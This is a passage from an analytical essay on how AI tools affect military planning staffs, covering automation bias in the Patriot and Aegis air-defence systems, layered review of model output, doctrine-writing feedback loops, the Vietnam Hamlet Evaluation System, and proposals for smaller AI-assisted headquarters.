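In the other exercise, on 1 July 2025, newly selected Army strategists had to propose a US policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. The scenario, the students' papers and Donovan's output did not mention Taiwan. The lead facilitator raised it, remarking that students had been leaving Taiwan out of their proposals since it stopped being a popular topic in the news. The students' final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they had not simply copied the model.

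Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason abductively, by which they mean drawing inferences about problems without precedent, and that no amount of prompting would help. The exercise is weak evidence for this, because Taiwan is not a new subject in writing about conflict with China, and they do not report that anyone asked the model what the group had left out. A simpler explanation is that the model kept to the problem as the students had framed it.

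Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, report that in a week-long game in May 2025 the AI tool Donovan estimated movement times without calculating them, lacked geographical reasoning and could not retrieve earlier exchanges without help. The programme that paid for the licences could not pay the vendor to fix these faults. Wilcox and Pfaff call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential", and newer models have long since surpassed GPT-4o. A current model with a calculator and a map would avoid most of these faults, and would probably have detected the resource limits in July. But its remaining mistakes would be harder to spot, and a team might take much longer than thirty minutes to find one.

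Teams can also neglect the software. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) examines four planning exercises at the Marine Corps' staff college in which some students had access to a language model. The students tended to consult one another instead, and used the model less as planning went on. They were keenest to use it outside their own field, as when an artillery officer had to act as a logistics or information planner. Students working in their own specialities often found its answers redundant. This is sensible for each officer, but it means a staff relies on the model most in the areas where its members are least able to check its answers.

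Some groups do check a model's output. *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) reports that student staff groups at the college met during an exercise in November 2025 to validate the enemy reactions a model had produced.

A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division chose to use AI for some planning tasks and keep others for its staff, as its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, explained in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026). Every staff section used language models trained on Army doctrine for mission analysis and orders, but the brigade did not let the models develop courses of action because they "don't really understand three-dimensional space". In a realistic exercise in April 2026, the brigade could issue a warning order within half an hour of receiving the division's order. Its battalions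 had their own orders 72 hours early, and the staff spent more time on wargaming, which most divisions skip.

This headquarters adopted AI widely but kept its own standard for the central part of planning. Bell reported no comparison between the models' plans and the staff's, so it is unclear whether he judged the models correctly or the brigade showed algorithm aversion.

### Patriot and Aegis

The brigade's choice came from its commander, but in other cases a whole service has decided, through manuals and training, how far its people should rely on a machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a Georgetown University study, compares two air-defence systems that do nearly the same thing, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar, identify the hostile ones and guide missiles to them. Crews can identify targets by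 hand, let the system identify them, or let it fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because crews have very little time to decide whether to engage a ballistic missile. Training relied on rote drills, and Patriot had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, a person confirmed the engagement, as the system's semi-automatic mode required.

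Breaking Defense notes that the F-18 was lost after the Army had introduced safety measures to put people firmly in control. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, wrote in a 2017 paper for the Washington think tank CNAS that a poorly trained crew turns an automated system into a "de facto fully automated system".

Patriot crews also faced an unusually hard problem, because aircraft far outnumbered missiles. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the first 30 days of the war saw 41,000 aircraft sorties and nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile (a hypothetical rate), it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. A crew that had learned in drills to trust every alarm would then have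 been wrong about nearly a third of them, even though the system identified 99.99 per cent of friendly aircraft correctly.

The Navy put more weight on people. Several qualified sailors help identify each radar track, and a 1991 training manual warns that the equipment for telling friend from foe may be faulty. Yet in July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a military aircraft descending. On this reading, the disaster was closer to algorithm aversion than to automation bias. The 1991 manual may therefore reflect a lesson from the Vincennes as much as earlier practice.

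Other writers disagree about the cause. The Stanley Center says that the Aegis system misidentified the airliner and that the crew trusted it too much, partly because of a complicated interface. The Navy's investigation found that the recorded data showed the aircraft climbing, which favours the Georgetown account, although a confusing display could explain why the crew missed the climb.

Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, puts more blame on how the armed forces acquire software, with too little contact between users and developers. An earlier Patriot battery lost precision because it had run too long without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer on for so long. Ding applies the same explanation to the Vincennes and the 2003 shootdowns. If he is right, telling operators to trust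 the machine more or less would not address the main cause.

The Navy's approach also depends on the crew's ability to exercise judgement. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, fired at two US Navy jets over the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy's investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that there was a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Janes quotes the Navy as saying that the cruiser lacked "forceful backup", its term for crew members who speak up when a decision looks wrong.

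The two systems suggest that a default setting and a training syllabus can affect how much people defer, even when the software's functions are nearly identical, though two systems and a few accidents can't show which approach is safer. Headquarters face a similar choice. A staff whose software fills in the comparison of courses of action unless an officer objects is using the Army's approach to Patriot. If the officers score the plans before looking at the software's scores, they are closer to the Navy's approach.

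### Institutions that stop learning

*'Borgs in the Org' and the Decision to Wage War* (2025), by the political theorist Toni Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis, examines what such deference could do to a whole state. It considers governments that use AI to forecast attacks or interpret ambiguous warnings, while human leaders still decide whether to fight. The title refers to the Borg, part-machine beings in science fiction. "Borgs in the org" are AI systems so widespread in an organisation, and so much a part of its procedures, that leaders cannot leave them out of a decision as they could leave out an adviser.

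The argument starts from the idea that a state can decide and act in ways that do not reduce to its members' individual choices, and that it can also learn as an institution. To learn, the state first examines what it did and commits to change. It then alters its structures so that it will act differently whoever holds the posts.

Erskine and Davis use Britain's Iraq Inquiry as their example. Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced it in 2009, and Sir John Chilcot's report appeared seven years later. It found that Britain had joined the 2003 invasion before exhausting peaceful alternatives, and that Saddam Hussein had posed no imminent threat. Officials then re-examined how information and advice move through the government and how the government can revise a strategy that is going wrong. Erskine and Davis don't claim the reform was perfect or that it rules out another such war.

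They think AI could obstruct this kind of learning in four ways.

1. It disrupts deliberation. New flows of information bypass chains of command and lines of accountability, and the reviews that went with them lapse. Erskine and Davis accept that this may be temporary.
2. It obscures how the state reached a decision. An inquiry can establish what a system recommended but perhaps not why, so the record looks more informative than it is.
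3. It brings institutional automation bias, which has a weak and a strong sense. In the weak sense, many individuals each defer to a machine, and the effect compounds as their work moves up the hierarchy. In the strong sense, deference becomes part of the organisation's procedures and culture. For example, a new procedure might allow less time for checking a forecast, people might come to see the check as redundant, and someone might then remove it.
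4. It magnifies institutional conservatism. Organisations already resist change, and machine-learning systems interpret the present through data about the past, so options without a precedent may never come up.

The river crossing illustrates both senses of the bias. An intelligence officer accepts a model's estimate that the enemy battalion will stay where it is. The logistics section plans fuel around that estimate, and the planners use both the estimate and the fuel plan to compare courses of action. The commander then reads three documents that agree, but all three depend on one unchecked estimate. This is the weak sense, and more sceptical officers could prevent it. In the strong sense, the headquarters' standing procedures no longer include a step for checking the estimate, so a sceptical officer would have to find the time herself and explain why she was delaying the plan.

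Erskine and Davis argue that the four obstacles could together lead to institutional atrophy, in which disuse gradually erodes a state's capacity for self-criticism and reform. The state would then respond less to foreign condemnation and to the international norms that restrain states from going to war. In their view, a state must be able to learn before it can adopt such norms as its own. Learning does not guarantee restraint, however, because a state may consider a criticism and reject it.

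Erskine and Davis offer their conceptual argument as a provocation for other researchers to test. They give no case in which AI has already weakened a state's ability to learn.

### From war cabinets to planning staffs

Planning staffs get many more chances to learn than war cabinets. Thirteen years passed between the invasion of Iraq and Chilcot's report, whereas Bell's brigade found out within days whether its defence had held. The first obstacle may also work in reverse for a staff. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, expects commanders and staffs to spend less time assembling information and more time interpreting it and judging uncertainty. Bell's brigade did something similar when it used the time it saved for wargaming.

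Opacity is also a smaller problem if the staff keeps records. Staff can save a prompt and rerun it with one assumption altered to see whether the recommendation changes, which they can't do with an officer's past intuition. The worry about conservatism is the least convincing for current language models, because an officer can add last week's lessons to a prompt in minutes, while a new edition of a field manual takes years.

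Institutional automation bias applies much better here, and the Patriot case showed its main features. The Army's guidance set the default, its drills taught crews to react quickly, and people approved engagements they were nominally there to question. But the case is also evidence against atrophy, because the Pentagon could still examine the procedures into which the Army had built deference. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, investigated and in 2005 criticised Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software.

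Planning staffs could acquire the same bias despite good intentions. Chapa and Cantu recommend templates that require teams to include AI output at set points, including when they compare courses of action and assess risk. They want teams to use it to test their assumptions. But a hurried staff could paste in the output and skip the testing, and the finished document would look much the same.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that laboratory experiments with teams could test whether procedures produce deference. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment with a planning staff.

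### Four layers of review

Many headquarters would reply that several people review a plan before the commander approves it. Suppose a model's draft for the river crossing overstates how much weight the southern bank can bear. An engineer, the plans cell, the chief of staff and the corps headquarters each review the draft, and each has a 70 per cent chance of catching the error. If those chances are independent, the probability that all four miss it is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 per cent.

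The drafts are usually good, so the reviewers start to check only 30 per cent of them and trust the other layers to catch errors in the rest. Reviewers notice 70 per cent of the errors in the drafts they check, so each layer now catches 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 per cent, of errors and misses 79 per cent. The organisation chart still shows four layers of review, but 0.79⁴, or about 39 per cent, of errors now get past all four and reach the commander. That is 48 times as many as when the reviewers checked every draft, and the model would have to make one forty-eighth as many errors to offset it.

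Even diligent, sceptical reviewers may defer to the machine when it produces more than they can check. If a proper check takes ten minutes, one person can do 48 in an eight-hour day. That covers every draft if the software produces 48 a day, but only 30 per cent if it produces 160. An essay on targeting from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly distinguishes between how decision-support systems shape people's responses to a recommendation and how they expand the scale and speed of attacks.

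The calculation also assumes that the layers fail independently. Suppose instead that all four reviewers check the draft with the same model, which always catches the same 70 per cent of errors and misses the rest. The last three checks would then find no errors that the first had missed.

| How the four layers work | Errors that get past all of them |
|---|---|
| Every layer checks every draft independently | 0.8% |
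| Each layer checks 30% of drafts, chosen independently | 39% |
| All four check the same 30% of drafts, on quiet days, and none of the rest | 70% |
| Every layer checks every draft with the same model | 30% |
| Each layer checks 30% of drafts with the same model | 47% |
| Three layers use the same model and one checks without it | 9% |

A real model would fall somewhere between these cases, because its answers vary between runs and a second try sometimes finds an error the first missed. But any error the model never detects will get through, however many people use it to check. *Organizing Intelligence*, a research primer on AI in organisations, lists algorithm aversion and this kind of monoculture among the main difficulties for leaders who use AI in strategic decisions. Training and formal challenge procedures may get reviewers to check more often, but if they all check with the same model,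 30 per cent of errors will still get through.

Using different models to check a draft would help, as long as each one judges it without seeing earlier judgements. *Who Do LLMs Trust* (2026) tested how much models change their answers when they see earlier judgements, and found that they gave more weight to human experts than to other models. If a checking model can see that a colleague has already approved the draft, its agreement may be weak evidence that the draft is sound.

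In the table, having one reviewer work without the model cuts the share of errors that get through from 30 to 9 per cent. That assumes her blind spots differ from the model's, which may not be true if both learned from the same doctrine. In the War College exercise, the students and Donovan both left out Taiwan, and it took a facilitator who had seen the same omission in other students' proposals to point it out.

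## How outputs become doctrine, data and measures of performance

The fifth premise of the argument for reshaping is that the changes reinforce themselves, because today's machine output helps set later standards. This could happen through the manuals officers learn from, the stored plans software draws on, or the measures a force uses to judge its staffs. A bad habit in one headquarters could then do harm elsewhere, because the next headquarters would no longer be planning entirely for itself. The clearest documented case comes from the Vietnam War and involved a mainframe computer.

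### AI in the Army's doctrine office

*Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026) describes how the Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, which writes many of the US Army's main manuals, has adopted AI. Every writer gets basic training, and the directorate plans to have one expert, called a "master gunner", in each division. It is adding AI methods to the course for new doctrine writers and working with companies on a purpose-made tool for the whole Army. The tool should help most at the specialist schools, which are short of writers and time.

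So far, the writers have used these tools for modest tasks. One tool searches hundreds of texts for historical examples, a search that could once take a new author days. Others check grammar and readability. Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan, one of the writers, also uses a model to help him start a draft. His team once gave it some initial thoughts, got three paragraphs back and kept one sentence, which he called "really powerful and useful".

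Such heavy editing hardly suggests that AI is writing the manuals. But a count of sentences may understate its influence, because the team had wanted "some more meat for an idea" and the sentence it kept presumably provided that substance.

The director, Richard Creed, has set a rule that "humans will review every line of what an LLM produces for accuracy." How well this works depends on the reviewer's knowledge. In one case, an AI tool based a question for a doctrine test on an outdated manual, and the person making the test caught the error only because they were an expert on the topic. Task & Purpose's *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI* points out that the writers are not necessarily experts in every subject they cover. The most common error they see is an invented source, such as a 1994 article in Military Review by a Colonel Jones. A library search will show that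 the article does not exist, but an outdated rule is harder to catch because it appears in a real manual.

If a tool for finding historical examples kept ranking the same six battles first, every example in a new doctrine manual could be accurate, but no reviewer would see the battles ranked lower.

### From the exercise to the manual and back

Doctrine and the software that staffs use could influence each other in a loop. Developers supply a model with doctrine, as COA-GPT's designers did by putting extracts in its instructions. A staff uses the model to plan an exercise, and observers write a report. Doctrine writers look for lessons in the reports and revise the doctrine, which developers then supply to the next model.

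Most of these links already exist separately. McMahan uses Vantage, the Army's data platform, to study results from exercises with new equipment and formations. He told Task & Purpose that he can give a model 10, 20 or 30 reports and ask, "What is always the case here?"

Suppose that 24 of 30 reports came from brigades that planned with the same model, and that this model tends to place the reserve close behind the main attack. A doctrine writer who checked every report would confirm the pattern, because 24 brigades did place their reserves there. But the reports would contain only about seven independent opinions on where to put a reserve, one from the model and one from each of the other six brigades. If the manual then recommended the practice, it would become an official source for the next model.

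Nobody has shown this loop happening, and the public accounts do not trace any passage in a manual to an AI-drafted plan. DefenseScoop's *Army says it's using AI to help produce doctrine* reports that it is unclear which data the tools draw on, and the Army says the changes so far are small. The loop has also had little time to develop, since the current planning manual is older than GenAI.mil.

Armies had a loop like this long before AI. Officers plan as the manual taught them, so the lessons from their exercises tend to confirm the manual. But officers also forget the manual, misread it and disagree with it, and some of the resulting plans work well. A model that follows doctrine more faithfully than officers do would depart from it less often, giving armies fewer chances to learn from departures that work.

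### When a prediction changes what it predicts

Computer scientists study a more general form of this problem, called performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduces it with the example of a bank whose model rates a loan applicant as risky. The bank therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a two-step cycle in which the owner fits a model to the data and the use of the model then changes the data. The usual response is to retrain the model on the new data, which starts the cycle again.

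Retraining may eventually reach a stable point. Let θ stand for a model and D(θ) for the data that result when people act on it. Let L(θ, D) be the average error of model θ on data D. A model θₛ is performatively stable if

L(θₛ, D(θₛ)) ≤ L(θ, D(θₛ)) for every other model θ.

No other model would do better on the data that this one has helped to create. Retraining returns the same model, so its owner sees no reason to change it. But the best model, which Perdomo and colleagues call performatively optimal, is one whose error on the data it would create is no larger than any other model's error on the data that other model would create.

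The two can differ even in a very simple case. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin whose bias responds to the forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time without a forecast, and that each point of forecast above 50 adds a fifth of a point to the true chance. A forecast of 70 per cent raises the chance to 74. Retraining gives a forecast of 74, which raises the chance to 74.8, and with further retraining the forecast and the true chance converge at 75.

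A forecast of 75 per cent is stable and exactly matches the coin's true chance once the forecast has influenced it. A forecast of about 83 per cent would have a slightly smaller average squared error, even though it would raise the true chance to only about 77 per cent and so be wrong by more than six points. A more lopsided coin is easier to predict, which lowers the average error by more than the mistake raises it.

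Neither test asks whether the outcome is a good one. A bank can forecast defaults perfectly and still have caused some of them.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a stable point if the measure of error is mathematically well behaved and a small change in the model does not cause a large change in the data. Otherwise, retraining may never converge. Nobody seems to have measured how strongly a planning staff's output responds to a change of model, so it is unclear whether the theorem would apply to planning staffs.

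### An archive of plans

Suppose an army keeps an archive of plans, and its planning tool recommends whichever type is most common there. Half the plans are type A, and the rest are spread across several other types. The tool therefore recommends A every time, and 60 per cent of staffs accept. In each cycle, the army replaces half the archive with new plans.

The result depends on how the other 40 per cent of staffs choose. Suppose first that they copy the archive's mix. In the first cycle half of them choose A, so 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.50, or 80 per cent, of the new plans are type A. Averaging these with the old plans brings the archive to 65 per cent type A. In the second cycle 65 per cent of the copying staffs choose A, so 86 per cent of the new plans are type A and the archive reaches 75.5 per cent. In general, each cycle changes the archive's type A share from *a* to 0.7*a* + 0.3, so the share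 keeps rising towards 100 per cent.

If the other staffs plan independently and keep choosing A half the time, every batch of new plans is 80 per cent type A, and type A's share of the archive levels off at 80 per cent.

| Cycle | Share of type A if other staffs copy the archive | Share of type A if other staffs plan independently |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 75.5% | 72.5% |
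| 3 | 82.9% | 76.3% |
| 5 | 91.6% | 79.1% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 80.0% |

The two cases look identical after one cycle, so an army that checked early could not tell which it was in. The tool would also seem to improve, because its suggestion would have matched half of the staffs' plans before anyone used it and matches 80 per cent in the first cycle. A vendor could truthfully advertise that rise even though nobody had shown that type A wins more often.

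Greater scepticism about the tool helps less than one might expect. If 30 per cent of staffs accept the suggestion and the rest copy the archive, type A still reaches 90 per cent after ten cycles and keeps rising. If the rest plan independently, it levels off at 65 per cent. The number of independent plans matters more here than the acceptance rate. A second tool may not provide them, since different models sometimes give nearly the same answers.

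Research on real feedback loops partly supports this. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) lists predictive policing, recommendation systems and models that generate text or images among the settings where these loops arise, and cites work showing that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilise them. In the example, independent plans are the fresh data. Keeping all the old plans would slow the drift but not stop it if everyone else copied.

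The archive would also have no record of how the rejected plans would have worked. Statisticians call this problem selective labels. A bank, for example, learns only whether the people it lends to repay. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining on the accepted cases alone can misdirect the process and undermine the guarantee that it converges. The paper proposes a method that stays within a bounded distance of the true stable point and, under a further assumption, can use earlier accepted cases to narrow the uncertainty. The method seems promising for a bank with many loans, but a division that crossed in the north has the result of only one crossing and no evidence of how a crossing in the south would have gone.

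The example does not consider whether plans succeed or fail. If type A is the best plan, an archive full of type A plans reflects learning, and if it fails in use, staffs should stop accepting it. The drift is therefore worrying only where plans are rarely tested.

No public source describes an army whose planning tool draws on its own earlier plans, so the archive loop is only a possibility. Secrecy makes it less likely, because commercial models learn mainly from public text, which doesn't include real war plans. But the loop doesn't require retraining a model. A tool that retrieves similar past plans and gives them to a language model would carry the archive's mix of plans into the next draft the same day.

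### The Hamlet Evaluation System

A related loop occurred in Vietnam. The US defence secretary wanted a way to tell whether pacification, the campaign to bring the countryside under government control, was working. From January 1967, American advisers graded each hamlet in their districts every month, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). A computer in Saigon compiled their reports as the Hamlet Evaluation System.

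The Army soon paid for a study of whether the grades were reliable. Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968), in *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, interviewed 40 district advisers and compared some of their ratings with independent ones. Of 28 advisers, 20 agreed with the study's analysts, seven rated their hamlets higher and one rated them lower. Six of those seven knew no Vietnamese, which suggests that their higher ratings came from ignorance more than ambition. Pool and colleagues concluded that advisers were not inflating their scores.

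At the time, few senior officers paid the scores much attention, and only four of 18 provinces put definite emphasis on them. Pool and colleagues warned that if commanders began to stress the reports, advisers might hear "a call to show progress". Provinces also had no common criteria for rating advisers, so the hamlet scores might come to be used for that. Pool and colleagues recommended rewarding advisers for candour and accuracy. They also suggested that advisers add an asterisk when a grade changed only because they had come to know the hamlet better, so that nobody mistook it for a change in the hamlet.

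Whether advisers later inflated the scores remains disputed. David Donovan, who watched the collection during his tour, wrote in a memoir that advisers feigned progress by raising their answers over time. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, doubt that his experience was typical, because scores tended to fall during the years they studied. But the government used the scores to claim success. Hunt, in *New Directions*, writes that the Nixon White House found the system's results vague and knew that claims based on them met with scepticism. Higher scores had become a goal for the government, even if most advisers reported honestly.

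The evidence of distortion is stronger for the count of enemy dead. In a 1970 internal report cited by Dell and Querubin, the Army's general counsel found "a certain inescapable logic" in the charge that emphasis on the count led troops to break the rules of engagement. The Army also favoured measures such as the amount of ammunition it fired, and the Air Force counted sorties and bomb tonnage, so each service could show progress by doing more of what it already did.

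### From a score to an air strike

In 1969 the Americans replaced the advisers' overall grades with a formula. Advisers and their staffs answered 169 questions about each hamlet, and a computer combined the answers into 19 partial scores between 1 and 5. It rounded each score to a whole number, so that 4.4999 became 4 and 4.5001 became 5, and then merged them into a single grade. The formula relied on estimates of how likely each answer was in a secure or an insecure hamlet. For at least one part of the formula, the designers asked officers in the field for these estimates. The officers disagreed widely, and the designers dropped the extreme estimates and averaged the rest.

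Air Force planners used the grade as one of several considerations when they allocated air strikes in advance. In a shorter article with the same title, Dell and Querubin explain that these planners saw only the rounded number because the computer never saved the exact one. Pool and colleagues had said in 1968 that the older scores were not reliable enough for planning hamlet by hamlet, but they also hoped, a little inconsistently, that advisers would use them to pick priority areas for operations.

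The rounding later allowed Dell and Querubin to measure the bombing's effects. Hamlets just below a threshold were much like those just above it, but aircraft were significantly more likely to bomb the ones below. Moving from no strikes to the average level raised the chance that a village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, compared with an average of 38 per cent. It also cut by 25 points the chance that the local government collected taxes. The damage to security then lowered the hamlet's next quarterly score, which made further bombing more likely.

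This loop has been observed, and the evidence that one step caused the next is unusually good. Unlike in the archive example, nobody was retraining the formula on its results, but the score helped cause the insecurity it recorded. A planner who reviewed a year of reports would have found that hamlets with low scores often turned out to be dangerous, and might have trusted the system more.

Before 1968, planners had to answer a detailed set of questions to allocate a sortie, presumably so that some sorties would be stopped. As the air war grew, the military also cut this procedure down so that planners could allocate sorties in large numbers.

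### What speed, options and target counts reward

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. AI planning tools come with several convenient numbers that commanders could use for the same purpose.

Speed has the most official support. The U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026), guidance that the vice chief of staff issued in October, says that soldiers must "sense, decide, move, and strike faster". It tells the Army to reinforce its approach in training, education and doctrine. The foreword also insists that judgement and discipline matter, but generals cannot measure a staff's judgement as directly as they can time its work.

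The demand for speed is reasonable, because a late plan can get people killed. But if a commander rates a staff by the hours from receiving a mission to issuing the order, the staff can improve its rating by dropping the wargame, and the omission may not matter until the guns are in the wrong place. Measuring how much time subordinate units had left to prepare would at least track something they need, though it still wouldn't measure the quality of the order.

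A tool can increase the number of options it produces without making them more useful. For a river crossing, it could list the southern crossing at 0400, 0410 and 0420 as three courses of action. In the Air Force's tests, companies produced about 300 solutions per problem. Many of these may have differed in substance, but the total alone can't show whether they did. Officers would learn more by counting how many options would lead the enemy to respond differently.

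Targets per day is the measure closest to the Vietnam precedent. Sampson, a former Army officer, reports in Army Times that the service's leaders expect a large war to produce thousands of targets a day, more than people could handle, so they do need volume. But suppose one cell proposes 200 targets a day and is right about 90 per cent of them, while another proposes 50 and is right about 98 per cent. The first looks four times as productive but makes 20 mistakes a day, compared with one for the second. Even if all 200 targets were real, destroying them might do nothing for the campaign. The published totals from the Iran war also don't show how many targets were correctly identified or whether destroying them helped the campaign.

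These measures can also change who has influence. The Scholars Strategy Network, which publishes researchers' policy briefs, draws on H. R. McMaster's history of the Vietnam War to suggest that heavy reliance on numbers shifts control from people in the field to analysts at headquarters. An intelligence officer who thinks a target is pointless would then have to argue against the figures used to measure her section's performance.

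A 2014 history by CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, describes how leaders had dismissed the measures used in Vietnam as useless by the end of that war, and how the quantitative approach returned with better computers. In later wars, some senior commanders chose measures that would show progress to politicians and the public. CNA also found that demand for measurement rises when progress is hard to see.

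No public evidence shows that any army now rates or promotes its planners by planning time or by the number of options or targets they produce, so this incentive is only a possibility so far. The 1968 study also found no such link in Vietnam, but it raised concerns about what would happen once commanders began to care about the measures.

### Combat experience and the drone manuals

War can interrupt these loops from outside, as in the Army's recent work on drones. The U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve 'drone dominance'* (2026) describes a change in how the service writes its manuals. The Army now gives soldiers new drones in stages, lets them learn by using them and revises doctrine as they gain experience. "As operational forces gain expertise, we can better determine what the doctrine should say," Creed said.

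The results have come fairly quickly. In March 2025 the Army updated Field Manual 3-0, its main manual on operations. The new edition includes examples from the war in Ukraine and tells units to "protect against constant observation" and to make first contact with the enemy through sensors, unmanned systems or the smallest possible element. By March 2026, one Army school was finishing a manual on using small drones and another was revising the one on shooting them down. When these detailed manuals change, the directorate also reconsiders the broader ones.

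This content came from what Russian and Ukrainian soldiers learned about drones, not from asking a model what previous manuals had in common, and American doctrine had to catch up. The push for change also came partly from above, since the Pentagon had already made "drone dominance" a priority and would have wanted new manuals anyway. Still, the episode is strong evidence against the idea that doctrine will simply recycle what machines have written.

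Doctrine writers now search for lessons from Ukraine with the same AI software they use for other material. According to Creed, experts who follow the war closely send weekly updates, which go into the databases the software searches. This could speed up corrections to doctrine, because a writer can find a relevant report in minutes. It could also weaken those corrections if the software favours observations repeated in many reports over a single report of something new. There is no public evidence on which effect is larger.

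Combat also gave clear signals in Vietnam. When bombing drove villagers towards the insurgents, the hamlet's next score correctly fell. Planners took the lower score as a reason to bomb again, because the system measured how dangerous a hamlet was but not why. It is easier to learn from drone attacks, because a crew that loses a vehicle to a drone usually knows what hit it. After a failed river crossing, the division may never agree on whether the cause was the plan, the staff, the software or the enemy's luck.

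## Smaller staffs, lost skills and the difficulty of going back

A headquarters can switch off planning software it no longer wants, but it can plan without the software only if enough of its officers still know how. The fifth premise of the argument for reshaping is partly that the changes are hard to reverse. Most headquarters have so far added AI without changing their staff posts, as Canter found at the Pentagon. Some reformers now want to redesign the staff itself, which would be much harder to undo than a software contract.

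### Three designs for a smaller staff

Western headquarters still divide their officers into numbered sections, such as 2 for intelligence and 4 for logistics. The system grew out of French reforms that Napoleon used and the Prussians refined. The political scientist Benjamin Jensen, who also led the tests of language models in nuclear crises, thinks it is outdated. In American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures*, he argues that headquarters have added people for each new field, such as space, until coordinating them became a burden.

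Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025), in *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, propose three replacements, each based on the work of a different sociologist.

- The Networked Staff keeps the familiar sections but reduces each to a few officers with their own AI agent. At the river, the intelligence agent would predict where the enemy battalion will move, and the artillery agent would turn that into a list of targets and check it against the ammunition available. Officers would review the results.
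- The Relational Staff has the fewest people. Several clusters of agents each plan the whole operation, perhaps one crossing in the north and another in the south. The commander or a few senior officers, called "switchers", compare the plans and choose.
- In the Adaptive Staff, a small team works with a planning agent. Other agents check each draft against supplies, readiness and the enemy's likely moves, then send corrections back. The plan is never final.

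Jensen and Strohmeyer call their comparison of these designs a set of wargames, but nobody made decisions as a player, which the US military's definition of a wargame requires. The team loaded more than 200 texts on sociology, staff history and American and Chinese doctrine into Donovan, Scale AI's platform. It then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini how each design would cope with a Chinese blockade, a missile campaign and an amphibious landing. In the winter of 2024, three workshops of about ten experienced officers discussed the answers. The models' average scores were 4.39 for the Adaptive Staff, 3.90 for the Relational and 3.59 for the Networked.

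The differences were statistically significant, but that shows only that the models gave fairly consistent scores. As with the 10,000 simulated river crossings, repeating the question can't show whether the underlying assumptions are right. The averages also compare the three new designs only with one another, not with the existing staff. The report's summary lists the Adaptive Staff as scoring highest across all models and scenarios, but its discussion of the landing campaign describes Claude as strongly favouring the Relational Staff, with ChatGPT largely agreeing.

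Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results "only illustrative" and reasonably ask for several years of experiments, with annual reports to Congress. An army that adopted the Adaptive Staff on the present evidence would be basing its staff structure on the output of the language models that the staff would use. According to the study's summary page, *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, the Pentagon's AI office paid for the work, and Strohmeyer is a director at Scale AI, which wants to sell the agents. Even so, Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* calls for a proper test, in which every major wargame that uses AI would compare staffs with and without agents.

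Richards and Arrington make a more cautious proposal. They would shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, which mainly merges intelligence reports and updates running estimates, but largely keep the part that coordinates this information and is accountable for it. They want the Pentagon to try alternative designs in one headquarters first.

The same officer often compiles an estimate and answers for it. An engineer who tells the commander that the division can bridge one site by Thursday can defend that judgement because she rang the bridging company and heard hesitation about the third set of equipment. If software compiles the estimate, someone has to answer for a judgement that nobody on the staff made.

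It is also unclear whether AI will reduce the total amount of work. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay observes that over the past half-century armed forces have become more dependent on information systems and "more fraught with coordination problems". A headquarters that cuts officers could end up needing an equal number of technicians, like the contractors' engineers who supported the XVIII Airborne Corps.

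### Survival and redundancy

The best reason for smaller headquarters is that they are harder for an enemy to find, which has little to do with the quality of planning. A large command post needs many vehicles, generators and radios, which drones and electronic sensors can detect. Jensen points to the "Graveyard of Command Posts" in Ukraine, where precise artillery and missiles targeted static Russian headquarters. He also includes a satellite image of a US brigade training in California that shows the command posts' electronic emissions in bright red. A smaller staff could spread out more, move more often and transmit less.

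But a headquarters also needs several people who can do the same job to keep working through disruption. Richards and Arrington warn that a small staff may have too few of them to cope with shocks such as cut network links or the loss of a section chief in the middle of a crisis.

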